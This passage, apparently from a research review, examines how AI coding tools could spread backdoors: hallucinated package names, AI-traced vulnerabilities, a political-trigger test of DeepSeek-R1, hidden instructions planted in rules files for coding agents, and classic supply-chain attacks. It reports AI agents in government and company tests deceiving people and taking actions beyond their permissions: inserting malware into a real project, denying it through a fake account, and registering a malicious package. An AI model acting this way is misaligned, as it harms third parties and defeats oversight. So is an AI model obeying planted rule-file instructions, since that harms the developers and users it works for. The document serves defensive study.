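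Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, tested 16 models and collected more than 205,000 invented package names. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The team then took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. According to the security company Socket, 43% of the invented names came back in all ten runs, while 39% never came back. An attacker could find the recurring names by repeating a few common questions. The 43% applies only to requests that had already produced an invented name, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary requests produce one.

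*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names the models mentioned were invented, and the open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer much worse than the others. Each model answered each question only once, so the study can't measure how often invented names recur or update the earlier 43% figure.

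It did find that 104 of the 2,282 invented names came from all five models. These names accounted for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented packages, or about 42%. A package registered under one of them could therefore reach customers of several AI companies, although registries block some of the 104 names and reserve others for particular organisations.

Attackers don't seem to have exploited this much so far. Over about six months, somebody registered 25 of the 2,282 names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov had accidentally left the list of shared names public for most of that time. The published names were registered no more often than the rest, but the test could only have detected a large increase. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

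An earlier experiment suggests how widely such a package could spread. Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models had repeatedly invented. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it received 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems also download packages, so far fewer developers may have used it.

Smaller models still invent many more package names. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models averaged 24.7% for Python, and looking up real packages before answering reduced this to 11.5%. The rate also depends on the request. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found rates of 0% to 10% for routine coding on models that run on a user's own computer, but 40% to 73% for requests designed to provoke the mistake.

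### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Programs written for lab tests rarely have users, so researchers at Georgia Tech started with published vulnerabilities in real software. According to their public tracker, Vibe Security Radar, they find the commit that fixed a flaw, trace the repaired lines to the commit that introduced them, and check that commit for marks left by AI tools. They then use an AI model to assess whether that commit caused the flaw.

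Researchers had confirmed 74 cases by spring 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reported six for January, 15 for February and at least 35 for March. The latest available total, on Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, is 78, including 43 rated critical or high. That count stops at March 24, 2026, and Panorama's *Vibe Coding* found it unchanged months later, so it can't be used to judge the rest of the year.

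Dividing 78 by the 46,831 security notices the tracker had scanned would not give AI's share of vulnerabilities, because only 24% of the notices came with a fix that the researchers could trace, and many AI tools leave no mark. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao of Georgia Tech called the 74 cases a lower bound and estimated that the real number was five to ten times higher. Zhao's example was OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with more than 300 security notices. AI appears to have written much of it, but the team found clear signs of AI in only about 20 of those cases.

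These cases show that AI-written flaws reach released software, including components used in devices. One flaw, in the encryption library wolfSSL, affected small processors of a kind common in embedded equipment, though an attacker needed physical access. The cases are weak evidence that the same flaw recurs across programs, because five of the ten most recent entries on the tracker's front page were in a single project, OpenClaw, and involved several different mistakes.

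### The DeepSeek-R1 test

An untampered model's mistakes might also depend on who the code is for. The security company CrowdStrike tested this on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The researchers combined each of 50 coding tasks with 121 variations of a sentence about the customer and sent each combination five times, making 30,250 requests per model. Another AI model rated the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also rated.

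CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt named no customer, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The code was also significantly less secure when prompts mentioned the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. None of these details was relevant to the coding tasks.

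The statistical evidence is weaker than the total of 30,250 requests suggests, because each variation received only 250. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 3% of comparisons, so three or four such gaps would be unsurprising when 120 variations are compared with the baseline. CrowdStrike did not publish the rates for all the variations, and Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that the company had picked an extreme case. On the forum LessWrong, gersonkroiz reported a failed attempt to reproduce the effect, but noted that CrowdStrike had left out many details and that the group making the attempt had no security background.

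If the effect is real, its cause is still disputed. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject causes bad behaviour elsewhere. A model trained to follow the Communist Party's positions might have learned to associate certain groups with something bad, and so written worse code for them. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* mentions another possible unintended cause, that the training data may contain poorer code from some regions.

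*DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), from the Washington research institute FDD, favoured the view that the model inserted vulnerabilities intentionally, arguing that they appeared only after it had finished its written reasoning. But CrowdStrike's report described refusals this way. The model sometimes planned an answer for Falun Gong in detail and then declined to give it. This points to trained censorship and isn't evidence that the model planned to insert flaws.

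Results CrowdStrike released earlier also fit the innocent explanations fairly well. Tom's Hardware reported that the highest rate of flawed code was 42.1%, for projects attributed to the Islamic State. China bans that group, but so do many governments with no interest in sabotaging Tibet, and a model could easily have learned a negative association with it from ordinary text.

Models can also react to particular words without anyone intending it. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found such "natural backdoors" in normally trained code models, because the training data happened to link certain names to certain answers. These backdoors were weaker than deliberate ones but could carry over between models trained on the same data. Most of the models were older, and several tasks involved analysing code instead of writing it. On balance, the DeepSeek-R1 test is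 poor evidence of sabotage, though it can't rule sabotage out.

In either case, the result would make a weak backdoor, because an attacker would not know in advance which programs were vulnerable or what flaws they had. At the reported rates, mentioning Tibet adds about one vulnerable answer in every 12, and the flaws vary. In one example the model left passwords or keys in the code, and in another it built a website whose administration page anyone could open.

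### What repetition offers an attacker

There is a fairly good case that models produce similar output at scale. Outsiders can predict patterns in models' output, and some of the mistakes recur across products and companies. A compromised model might be even more consistent, judging by the altered models that wrote their marker in every kernel file.

Repeated accidental flaws are no evidence that a backdoor would stay secret. Scanners recognise most of the recurring flaws in these studies, and a model may recognise its own mistakes when asked to check for them. In *Broken by Default*, models identified 78.7% of their own proven flaws in review. A deliberate backdoor could be harder to spot, but recurrence studies don't test that.

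Common mistakes could, however, hide a backdoor. Suppose a compromised model wrote a familiar flaw in 10% of programs when its trigger was present and in 5% otherwise. A tester who already suspected the right trigger and the right flaw would need roughly 430 programs written with the trigger and 430 without it to have a good chance of noticing the difference. That is affordable, since Kordonsky and colleagues spent $419.40 on their 900 websites. A tester who didn't know the trigger might spend far more and find nothing.

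Anyone can profile a public model for the mistakes it usually makes, including rival attackers and people who fix such flaws, so repetition doesn't give an attacker exclusive access either. Package names invented by a model are an exception because whoever registers a name first controls it, but the registration is public and the registry can remove the package.

### How prompts, existing code and edits add variety

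The recurrence experiments used short, complete requests and started from an empty project, conditions simpler than those of real development. Even then, on average only 12% to 36% of the flaws in a task, depending on the model, appeared under more than one of the five wordings. *The Language of Security* (2026) removed one grammatical element at a time from coding requests and found that small changes in wording affected how secure the code was. Explicitly asking for secure code had only a limited effect in *Broken by Default*, reducing the average rate of vulnerable code by four percentage points, to 60.8%.

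An agent working on an existing product also has to fit its changes to the existing code. If a login page uses the company's own password library, the agent may not be able to make the mistake that a model makes when it writes a login page from scratch. But the agent can also copy an old mistake from the existing code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) notes that developers often interleave AI-written and human-written code, which makes it harder to trace a flaw to its author.

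People also change the code. *SWE-chat* (2026) studied real sessions with coding agents and found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when developers left the coding to the AI, 0.15 when they shared it with the AI, and 0.12 when they wrote the code themselves. The kinds of work may have differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that developers' involvement prevented the flaws.

An edit can remove a flaw that has already shipped. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* describes a project called hysteria2, where GitHub Copilot added a weakness that might have let an attacker run commands. A later commit, also written with Copilot's help, removed it. Anyone who had installed a version released in between would have kept the weakness until they updated.

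## Reported attacks on developers' tools and shared packages

The recurring flaws in the previous section were accidental, but attackers have also put malicious code into software deliberately, usually by taking over a tool or package that developers already trusted. Unlike laboratory experiments, investigations of these attacks can show how many systems received the malicious code and how many of those the attacker went on to use.

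### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders in its build system added a backdoor to updates that the company signed and released between March and June 2020. SolarWinds told US regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed one of these updates.

The intruders used the backdoor against very few of these customers. In February 2021 the White House counted about 100 companies and nine federal agencies among the victims, and SolarWinds later estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through the update. Either count is about 0.6% of the customers who had the backdoor. The intruders probably stopped there more by choice than because going further was difficult. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, and spies who want to stay hidden have good reason to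 leave most victims alone.

The backdoor stayed secret for almost nine months, until the security company FireEye found it in December 2020 while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools. If each of the 18,000 customers had independently had even a 1% chance per year of noticing it, somebody would probably have found it within days. For copies of a signed update from a known supplier, the yearly chance of exposure per customer seems to have been far lower than the 5% per program assumed in an earlier section's examples of secrecy.

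An attack on XZ Utils, a free set of compression tools included in most Linux systems, narrowly failed. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending the project useful improvements. Other accounts, probably controlled by the same attacker, complained about slow progress and pressed the project's overworked maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor that worked through the program administrators use to log in to machines remotely. Only the holder of a secret key could use the backdoor.

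About five weeks later Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on March 29. By then the backdoor had reached test and early-release versions of Debian, Fedora and several other Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers run. Nobody has reported a break-in that used the backdoor.

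Freund was measuring performance when he found the backdoor, so the discovery involved a lot of luck. Reading the public source code would not have been enough to find it, because one essential part was only in the packaged releases.

### Trivy, LiteLLM and axios

In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP used Trivy, a security scanner, to reach an AI tool. Many projects run Trivy automatically when they build their software, to check it for known vulnerabilities. NopalCyber's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) reports that Trivy's developers had replaced their passwords and keys after an earlier break-in but missed some. On March 19 the group used the ones they had missed to publish a malicious version of Trivy.

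The group also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a component that runs Trivy during automatic builds, and all seven labels on a related one. A project that requested an older version by one of these labels would have received the malicious code. Staying on an old version is normally a sensible precaution against a bad update, but it gave little protection here unless the project identified the version by something the attackers couldn't redirect.

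LiteLLM, a Python package that connects programs to more than 100 language model providers, used Trivy in its builds. TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. These versions stole passwords and keys for cloud and AI services. SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting research by the security company Forcepoint, said that the attackers got in through the build rather than LiteLLM's source code repository, so a review of the source code could not catch the attack.

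OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) traced the whole campaign to a single stolen credential that nobody had cancelled. Paul McCarty, OpenSourceMalware's head researcher, was already telling a colleague about the Trivy compromise on March 19. Wiz, a security company that tracked the group, found that in each case somebody used the stolen credentials within hours and then explored the victims' cloud systems, as Thoughtworks reported. The SolarWinds intruders wanted to stay hidden, but a group that sells or exploits stolen credentials can profit from a break-in that lasts a day.

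TeamPCP's campaign ran through five software distribution channels and does not seem to have targeted AI systems in particular. Trend Micro concluded that LiteLLM was affected because of the tools it relied on. LiteLLM was still valuable to the attackers because a program that connects to many AI services holds the access keys for all of them.

Google tracks a group it calls UNC6780, which is almost certainly TeamPCP. NopalCyber says the two are the same. Infosecurity Magazine, summarising research that Google published in September 2026, describes UNC6780 as financially motivated and lists three registries the group attacked. All three are among the five channels that Trend Micro lists for TeamPCP.

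Axios, another widely used package, which programs use to send requests over the web, had a similar problem. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Suffers Two Data Exposures in Five Days* reported that malicious versions containing a remote-access program were available for about three hours on March 31. It advised developers who had updated Claude Code during those hours through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, to check whether they had received one. Anthropic now recommends its own installer instead of npm.

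Governments also attack shared packages. In *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that Amazon had linked a North Korean group to the surge in attacks on open-source software and had warned that generative AI was helping such groups disguise malicious packages. Attackers can therefore benefit from AI without compromising any developer's coding tool.

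### Hidden instructions for coding assistants

An attacker can also plant instructions for the AI that will work on a package, without changing the package's code. The security company Pillar Security demonstrated this with rules files, which hold a project's standing instructions for its coding agent. Few people check these files as carefully as they check code.

Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, described a rules file that looked harmless but contained hidden text that the AI could read. The researchers then asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page. The page loaded a script from a site the attacker controlled, and the agent did not mention the script in its reply. The same attack worked in GitHub Copilot.

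A planted rules file gives an attacker some of the advantages of a compromised model. It affects every team member's later sessions in the project, and it stays in place when somebody copies the project to start a new one. But the attacker must get the file into each project, and defenders who find it can delete it, which is much easier than removing a hidden behaviour from a model's parameters.

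Only the instructions were invisible. The script was in plain text in the finished page, where a reviewer could have asked why the page loaded something from an unfamiliar site. Pillar said that the technique could get malicious code past typical reviews, but Karliner gave no success rate, and no reviewers took part. The demonstration is good evidence that hidden instructions can change what an assistant writes, but weak evidence that the result would reach users. Pillar also had a commercial interest in the subject and offered a free scanner for such files.

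Cursor replied that the risk was the users' responsibility and not a vulnerability in its product. GitHub also said that users were responsible for reviewing Copilot's suggestions, but in May 2025 it began displaying a warning on its website when a file contains hidden text. In an actual attack in May 2026, a set of malicious packages known as TrapDoor contained hidden instructions for coding assistants.

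Ordinary bugs in an assistant can have a similar effect. Infosecurity Magazine describes a critical flaw in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, that could let a malicious outside service run code on a developer's computer as the agent connected to that service.

### The malicious Claude Code extension

The tampered Claude Code extension mentioned in the first section attacked developers' computers. The genuine extension lets developers use Anthropic's agent inside a code editor. Cursor, which SpaceX owns, said the malicious version was in its marketplace from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time on October 29, 2026, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*.

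Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reported that the security company Phorion had found the malicious code. The code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, let the attacker's key log in to the computer, and tried to open a connection back to the attacker. It also sent the attacker information about the user and the machine, including the names, but not the contents, of settings that appeared to hold passwords or keys. Those names would have shown the attacker which computers were worth returning to.

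The backdoor mostly failed because the attacker could log in only if the computer's remote-login service was running, and turning it on required administrator rights that the extension usually lacked. A bug in the malicious code also stopped it from turning the service on for many Macs. But the code still planted the key and sent the information, so the attacker could have logged in to a Mac whose owner later turned on remote login.

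Cursor put the number of affected users at no more than 5,000, but the attacker may have entered far fewer computers. That figure could also exclude some victims, because Cursor named only its own marketplace. Phorion saw the malicious version on Open VSX, a public marketplace that Cursor and other editors, such as Windsurf, rely on. If the extension was available in both places, people who used other editors could have installed it too.

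Cursor removed a malicious extension that posed as Claude Code, closed the marketplace, replaced its access keys and rebuilt the service, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026). It also worked with a hosting company to shut down the attacker's server. Uninstalling the extension was not enough, because it had installed separate files that could keep running. Microsoft reported that Anthropic had confirmed its systems were not breached. Microsoft also knew of no malicious copies in its own extension marketplace or on npm.

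In July 2025 the security company Kaspersky described a developer who lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a malicious extension through Cursor, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious VSX Extension "SleepyDuck" Uses Ethereum to Keep Its Command Server Alive* (2025). SleepyDuck, a later extension, was harmless when first published and became malicious in an update the next day, after 14,000 recorded downloads. The researcher who found it suspected that the attacker had inflated that number to make the extension rank higher in searches, so download counts are a poor measure of the number of victims.

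### The AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026 an AI agent in a British government test tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, although nobody had told it to attack that project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines what advanced models can do before their public release, ran the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing network with a new one.

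The test was very different from ordinary use because the agents had full internet access, so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the filters that AI companies normally use to block cyberattacks. The agents worked on virtual machines that separated them from the rest of AISI's systems. They did not break out of these machines, and did not need to, because they already had internet access.

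In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are not reliable estimates of how often each model would do this, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the actions also came from one long sequence by a single agent.

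That agent, running Mythos 5, chose its target by mistake. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* explains that the agent had seen a domain name in its test network's records and then found a real developer whose email address used the same domain. It concluded that infecting this developer's software would give it control of a machine in the test. The agent sent a pull request to one of the developer's projects, a network scanner called myNetwork. The change appeared to fix a crash but contained hidden code for installing malware.

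Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the code and posted a warning on the project's page that the pull request contained malware. He had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for open-source projects to work on, according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, which carried a Reuters interview.

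The agent denied it, and a second account the agent had created supported the denial. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the agent also replaced the malicious code with a new variant while claiming to have corrected an accident. It also sent deceptive emails to developers and left hidden instructions for AI coding tools.

Demir thought the other users were people and began to doubt his own conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Claude to help evaluate it. These checks confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons, so the code never reached myNetwork's users. Checking the code still carried some risk. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment while the code was running there.

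The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). AISI learned of it separately on the morning of July 28, when its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that conceals where internet traffic comes from. They ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general network monitoring because AISI was not monitoring the agents' actions in real time.

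AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and urged caution in interpreting the case. It had observed a few events under unusual conditions and could not say how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere. It tested the models in configurations that the public cannot buy. The institute also made mistakes that may have encouraged the behaviour. In some runs it gave agents on the harder network the instructions for the easier one, so the task seemed impossible without going outside the test. But agents behaved the same way in some runs with the right instructions.

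Critics focused more on the set-up. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" because the agents had open internet access and no filters. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read the published prompt and concluded that the models had found loopholes in their rules without breaking any. AISI agreed that it had never told the agents not to deceive people, and said it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction.

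It is also unclear whether the agent knew its targets were real. At one point it judged in its written reasoning that GitHub was probably genuine, but iTnews reported that it still seemed to think the developers were part of the exercise. AISI called the evidence mixed. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic later described the model's behaviour as severe.

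The open internet connection and the missing filters explain how the agent was able to attack strangers, but not fully why it kept deceiving them after somebody had caught it. For the spread of backdoors, the most important finding is that one agent attempted nearly the whole job by itself, choosing a project, writing the malicious code and campaigning for its approval. The attack on XZ Utils also combined a helpful contributor with supportive strangers, but the attackers spent more than two years earning trust, whereas the agent spent a day and a half and failed. An attacker who could run such agents cheaply might still try hundreds of projects, and AISI noted that in several cases human vigilance had been the only obstacle.

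### A malicious package from another test

A separate test did put malicious code on other people's computers. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, where developers download open-weight models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs.

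In one of the three incidents, Mythos 5 found a document telling employees of a fictional company to install a Python package that did not exist. The model registered the name on the real PyPI and uploaded a malicious package. Slopsquatting also relies on registering the names of nonexistent packages, but this name came from a document in the test rather than from another model's mistake.

The package was available on PyPI for about an hour before the site's automatic checks removed it, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new Python packages to check them for malware. The model obtained the company's credentials through the scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems. The company did not notice the break-in until Anthropic contacted it.

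Fifteen systems in an hour is a small number, and a new package with no real users may attract mostly automatic scanners. The harm to the one company is more informative, because an attacker doesn't need a popular package if even one machine that installs it holds useful credentials.

Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (training a model to behave as its makers intend). It later said that this model's environment had offered clear evidence that the model was on the real internet. When researchers edited the record of the run to make this clearer, the model still took offensive actions, so the configuration error explains only part of what happened.

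### How the attacks compare

Five of the cases have figures that allow a rough comparison.

| Case | Way in | Who received the code | Known exploitation | Time until discovery or removal | Who or what noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Build system | Fewer than 18,000 customers | About 100 organisations | Almost nine months | A victim |
| XZ Utils | Trusted maintainer's account | Users of test and early-release Linux versions | None known | About five weeks | An engineer measuring performance |
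| Claude Code extension | Extension marketplace | Up to 5,000 users | Information sent; remote access mostly failed | About 11 hours | A security company |
| myNetwork pull request | Persuasion | Nobody through the project | A student's isolated environment, briefly | Within 34 hours | A student |
| Python package in Anthropic's test | Unclaimed package name | 15 systems | One company | About an hour | The registry's automatic checks |

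The quickest discoveries involved code that acted conspicuously as soon as it arrived, such as by contacting an outside server. SolarWinds' backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks, and the one in XZ Utils did nothing until somebody with the right key connected. A flaw written by a compromised model would probably resemble these two, because it could sit in a program without sending anything until an attacker used it. The quick discovery of malicious extensions and packages is therefore a poor guide to how soon anyone would find such a flaw.

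In all of these cases, including TeamPCP's campaign, the attackers relied on stolen credentials, tampered packages, hidden instructions, unclaimed names or persuasion. None is a confirmed case of a compromised model putting a backdoor into shipped software. The Mythos 5 agents did write malicious code, but nobody had secretly altered them to do so. Semgrep also knew of no deliberate poisoning of a widely used open model.

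Attackers may have had easier options, since someone with a stolen key can publish a malicious package the same day, without waiting for developers to encounter a trigger.

### What case reports cannot show

This section covers only attacks that somebody found, recognised and made public, so the best-hidden ones are missing. The reported ones are probably shorter and clumsier than attacks in general. If Freund had not been measuring login times, the XZ Utils backdoor might have spread to stable versions of Linux without being reported.

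The gap is largest for recent attacks, because investigators have had less time to find them. Suppose attackers began planting backdoors through compromised models two years ago and continued at a steady rate, and each backdoor had a constant chance of discovery and took three years on average to find. Investigators would have found only about 27% of them by now. If attackers had planted five, there would be about a 21% chance that investigators had found none. With 20, the chance would be about 0.2%.

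On these assumptions, a lack of confirmed cases would be fairly strong evidence against dozens of such backdoors and weak evidence against a handful. The evidence would be weaker in both cases if investigators mistook some of the backdoors for accidental flaws. That mistake is more likely with a missing check in a login page than with hidden malware like that in the myNetwork pull request.

Case reports also can't establish how often attacks fail, since companies have little reason to announce a malicious pull request they rejected. AISI's count is unusual because it includes all 122 runs, most of which went as intended. Public accounts of attacks by criminals and governments have no such total.

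## Studies of whether code review catches planted flaws

The malicious pull request to myNetwork failed because a student happened to read it closely. How often review would stop a code backdoor depends on how many changes get reviewed and how often reviews find hidden flaws. Researchers have good data on the number of reviews, but they know much less about how well reviews catch planted flaws, and nearly all of the experiments tested software rather than people.

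### How much AI-written code people review

Amplifying sampled 268 pull requests that coding agents had written and developers had merged between July 30 and August 28, 2026. To leave out personal experiments, it included only projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars (bookmarks from other GitHub users). Someone other than the author had reviewed 44% of the pull requests. Developers sent nearly all of Cursor's and Copilot's work to a human reviewer, but merged most of the work by Codex and Cognition's Devin without one. They merged Devin's unreviewed changes after a median of 20 minutes, compared with 1.8 hours for its reviewed ones.

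Amplifying's headline says that most merged agent work "still passes a human", but its own figure is 44%. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 38% to 50%, and the differences between tools are based on even fewer cases.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), a much larger study, found more review. It examined public AI projects from 224 organisations, which merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, much the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared when the researchers gave every contributor equal weight, so a minority of prolific contributors probably caused it.

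The exception was a group of 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, usually with automation. The share of their work reviewed by humans fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The researchers defined this group by volume alone, so some of its code may not be AI-generated.

Human reviewers also left fewer comments per changed line. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI, and to 46% for the others. This doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers made less effort, because the same number of comments on a longer change gives a lower rate. But each line now gets less discussion, and a backdoor may take up only one line.

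Projects may give the least review to the code that most needs it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people working with AI received no explicit review before they were closed. About two thirds of these pull requests came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. Projects approved these contributors' changes faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members, whereas among people working without AI, outsiders waited longer than core members. The attacker behind the XZ Utils backdoor spent more than two years earning the kind of trust that some projects now seem to give unfamiliar contributors who use AI.

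### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of what happens to code review as AI writes more of the code. It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company was labelling about 90% of them as AI-authored.

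The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, and approved about half without writing anything.

The number of pull requests without human review grew more than their share did, because the total was also growing. Originally, about 11 of every 100 had no human review. By April 2026 the company was producing 310 pull requests for every 100 it had produced before, and about 99 of those had none, a roughly ninefold increase.

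When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those with the AI label were as likely as the others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. Bodkin and colleagues similarly found that the gap disappears when each contributor counts equally. In both studies, the volume of code seems to have reduced the attention reviewers gave to all code, not just AI-written code.

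### Why reversals miss hidden flaws

Despite all this, the share of changes that the company's developers later reversed did not rise, and even declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they say little about backdoors. A reversal happens only after several other things have happened:

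share reversed = share with a fault × chance that somebody notices × chance that they undo the whole change

An ordinary bug stops a page from loading or makes a customer complain, so somebody notices within days. A program with a backdoor works properly for everyone except the attacker, so the chance that anyone notices is close to zero. The company's reversal rate would have been the same whether it had merged one backdoor or a hundred. SolarWinds' customers ran the tampered updates for almost nine months before anyone had a reason to undo them.

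Less human review could also keep reversals low, because people would notice fewer faults. He and colleagues acknowledge that reversals miss defects and security incidents, and that a growing number of changes dilutes the reversal rate. Reversals per developer rose about 1.4-fold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these repaired old code or new AI-written code.

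### The Linux kernel's sign-off rule

The Linux kernel project makes a named person responsible for every change. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) describes the rule, which arrived with Linux 7.0. Whoever submits AI-assisted code must review all of it, confirm that it meets the licence terms and sign it off in their own name. AI agents may not sign off code, and the submission should carry an "Assisted-by" tag naming the tool and model. Other projects are stricter. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, and the NetBSD operating system requires written approval from its core developers for such code.

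A signature shows who is accountable for code, but not whether that person understood it. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without understanding is meaningless, and quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose that AI companies let independent auditors pick pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If nobody could, the company would have to stop any release that depended on that work until somebody could.

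In July 2026, kernel developers argued over whether to keep the disclosure tag. Corbet, who counted the tagged commits in Linux 7.2, wrote that the project should either enforce the rule or drop it, since "a rule that everybody ignores is less than useful". He could not guess whether the tags would ever help trace security problems to a particular model.

Christian Brauner, who maintains parts of the kernel, thought the tags were useless and served as free advertising for AI companies. In *coding-assistants*, Brauner (2026) proposed dropping the general rule and letting each part of the kernel set its own. He argued that details of AI use matter mostly during review, so they don't belong in the permanent record.

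Reviewers can judge ordinary bugs without knowing who or what wrote the code. But separate disclosure rules for each part of the kernel would leave gaps in the record that developers would need to trace a compromised model's code. Neither separate rules nor a single kernel-wide rule would catch an attacker who knowingly submits a backdoor, because the attacker has no reason to disclose anything.

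### Planted flaws in source code

There is hardly any recent evidence on how well people find planted backdoors. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) gave 14 machine-learning practitioners two pairs of scripts that define AI models, with a backdoor in one script of each pair. The participants spent 15 minutes choosing the script they preferred from each pair, without knowing about the backdoors. The researchers then told them a backdoor might be present and gave them five more minutes to look for it.

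The researchers treated the results as qualitative evidence because 14 people are too few for a reliable detection rate. Ordinary review is also harder in some ways, since nobody narrows the search to four files or tells reviewers what to look for. Without a detection rate for people, it is impossible to say how much human review protects the 44% or 68% of changes that receive it.

Automated tests have produced firmer numbers. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) introduces Lily, a tool based on fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs, usually to make it crash. Lily instead monitors the program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. It raises an alarm if an input makes the new version of the program do something unusual and the old version responds differently to the same input. It then lists the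 changed lines that seem responsible.

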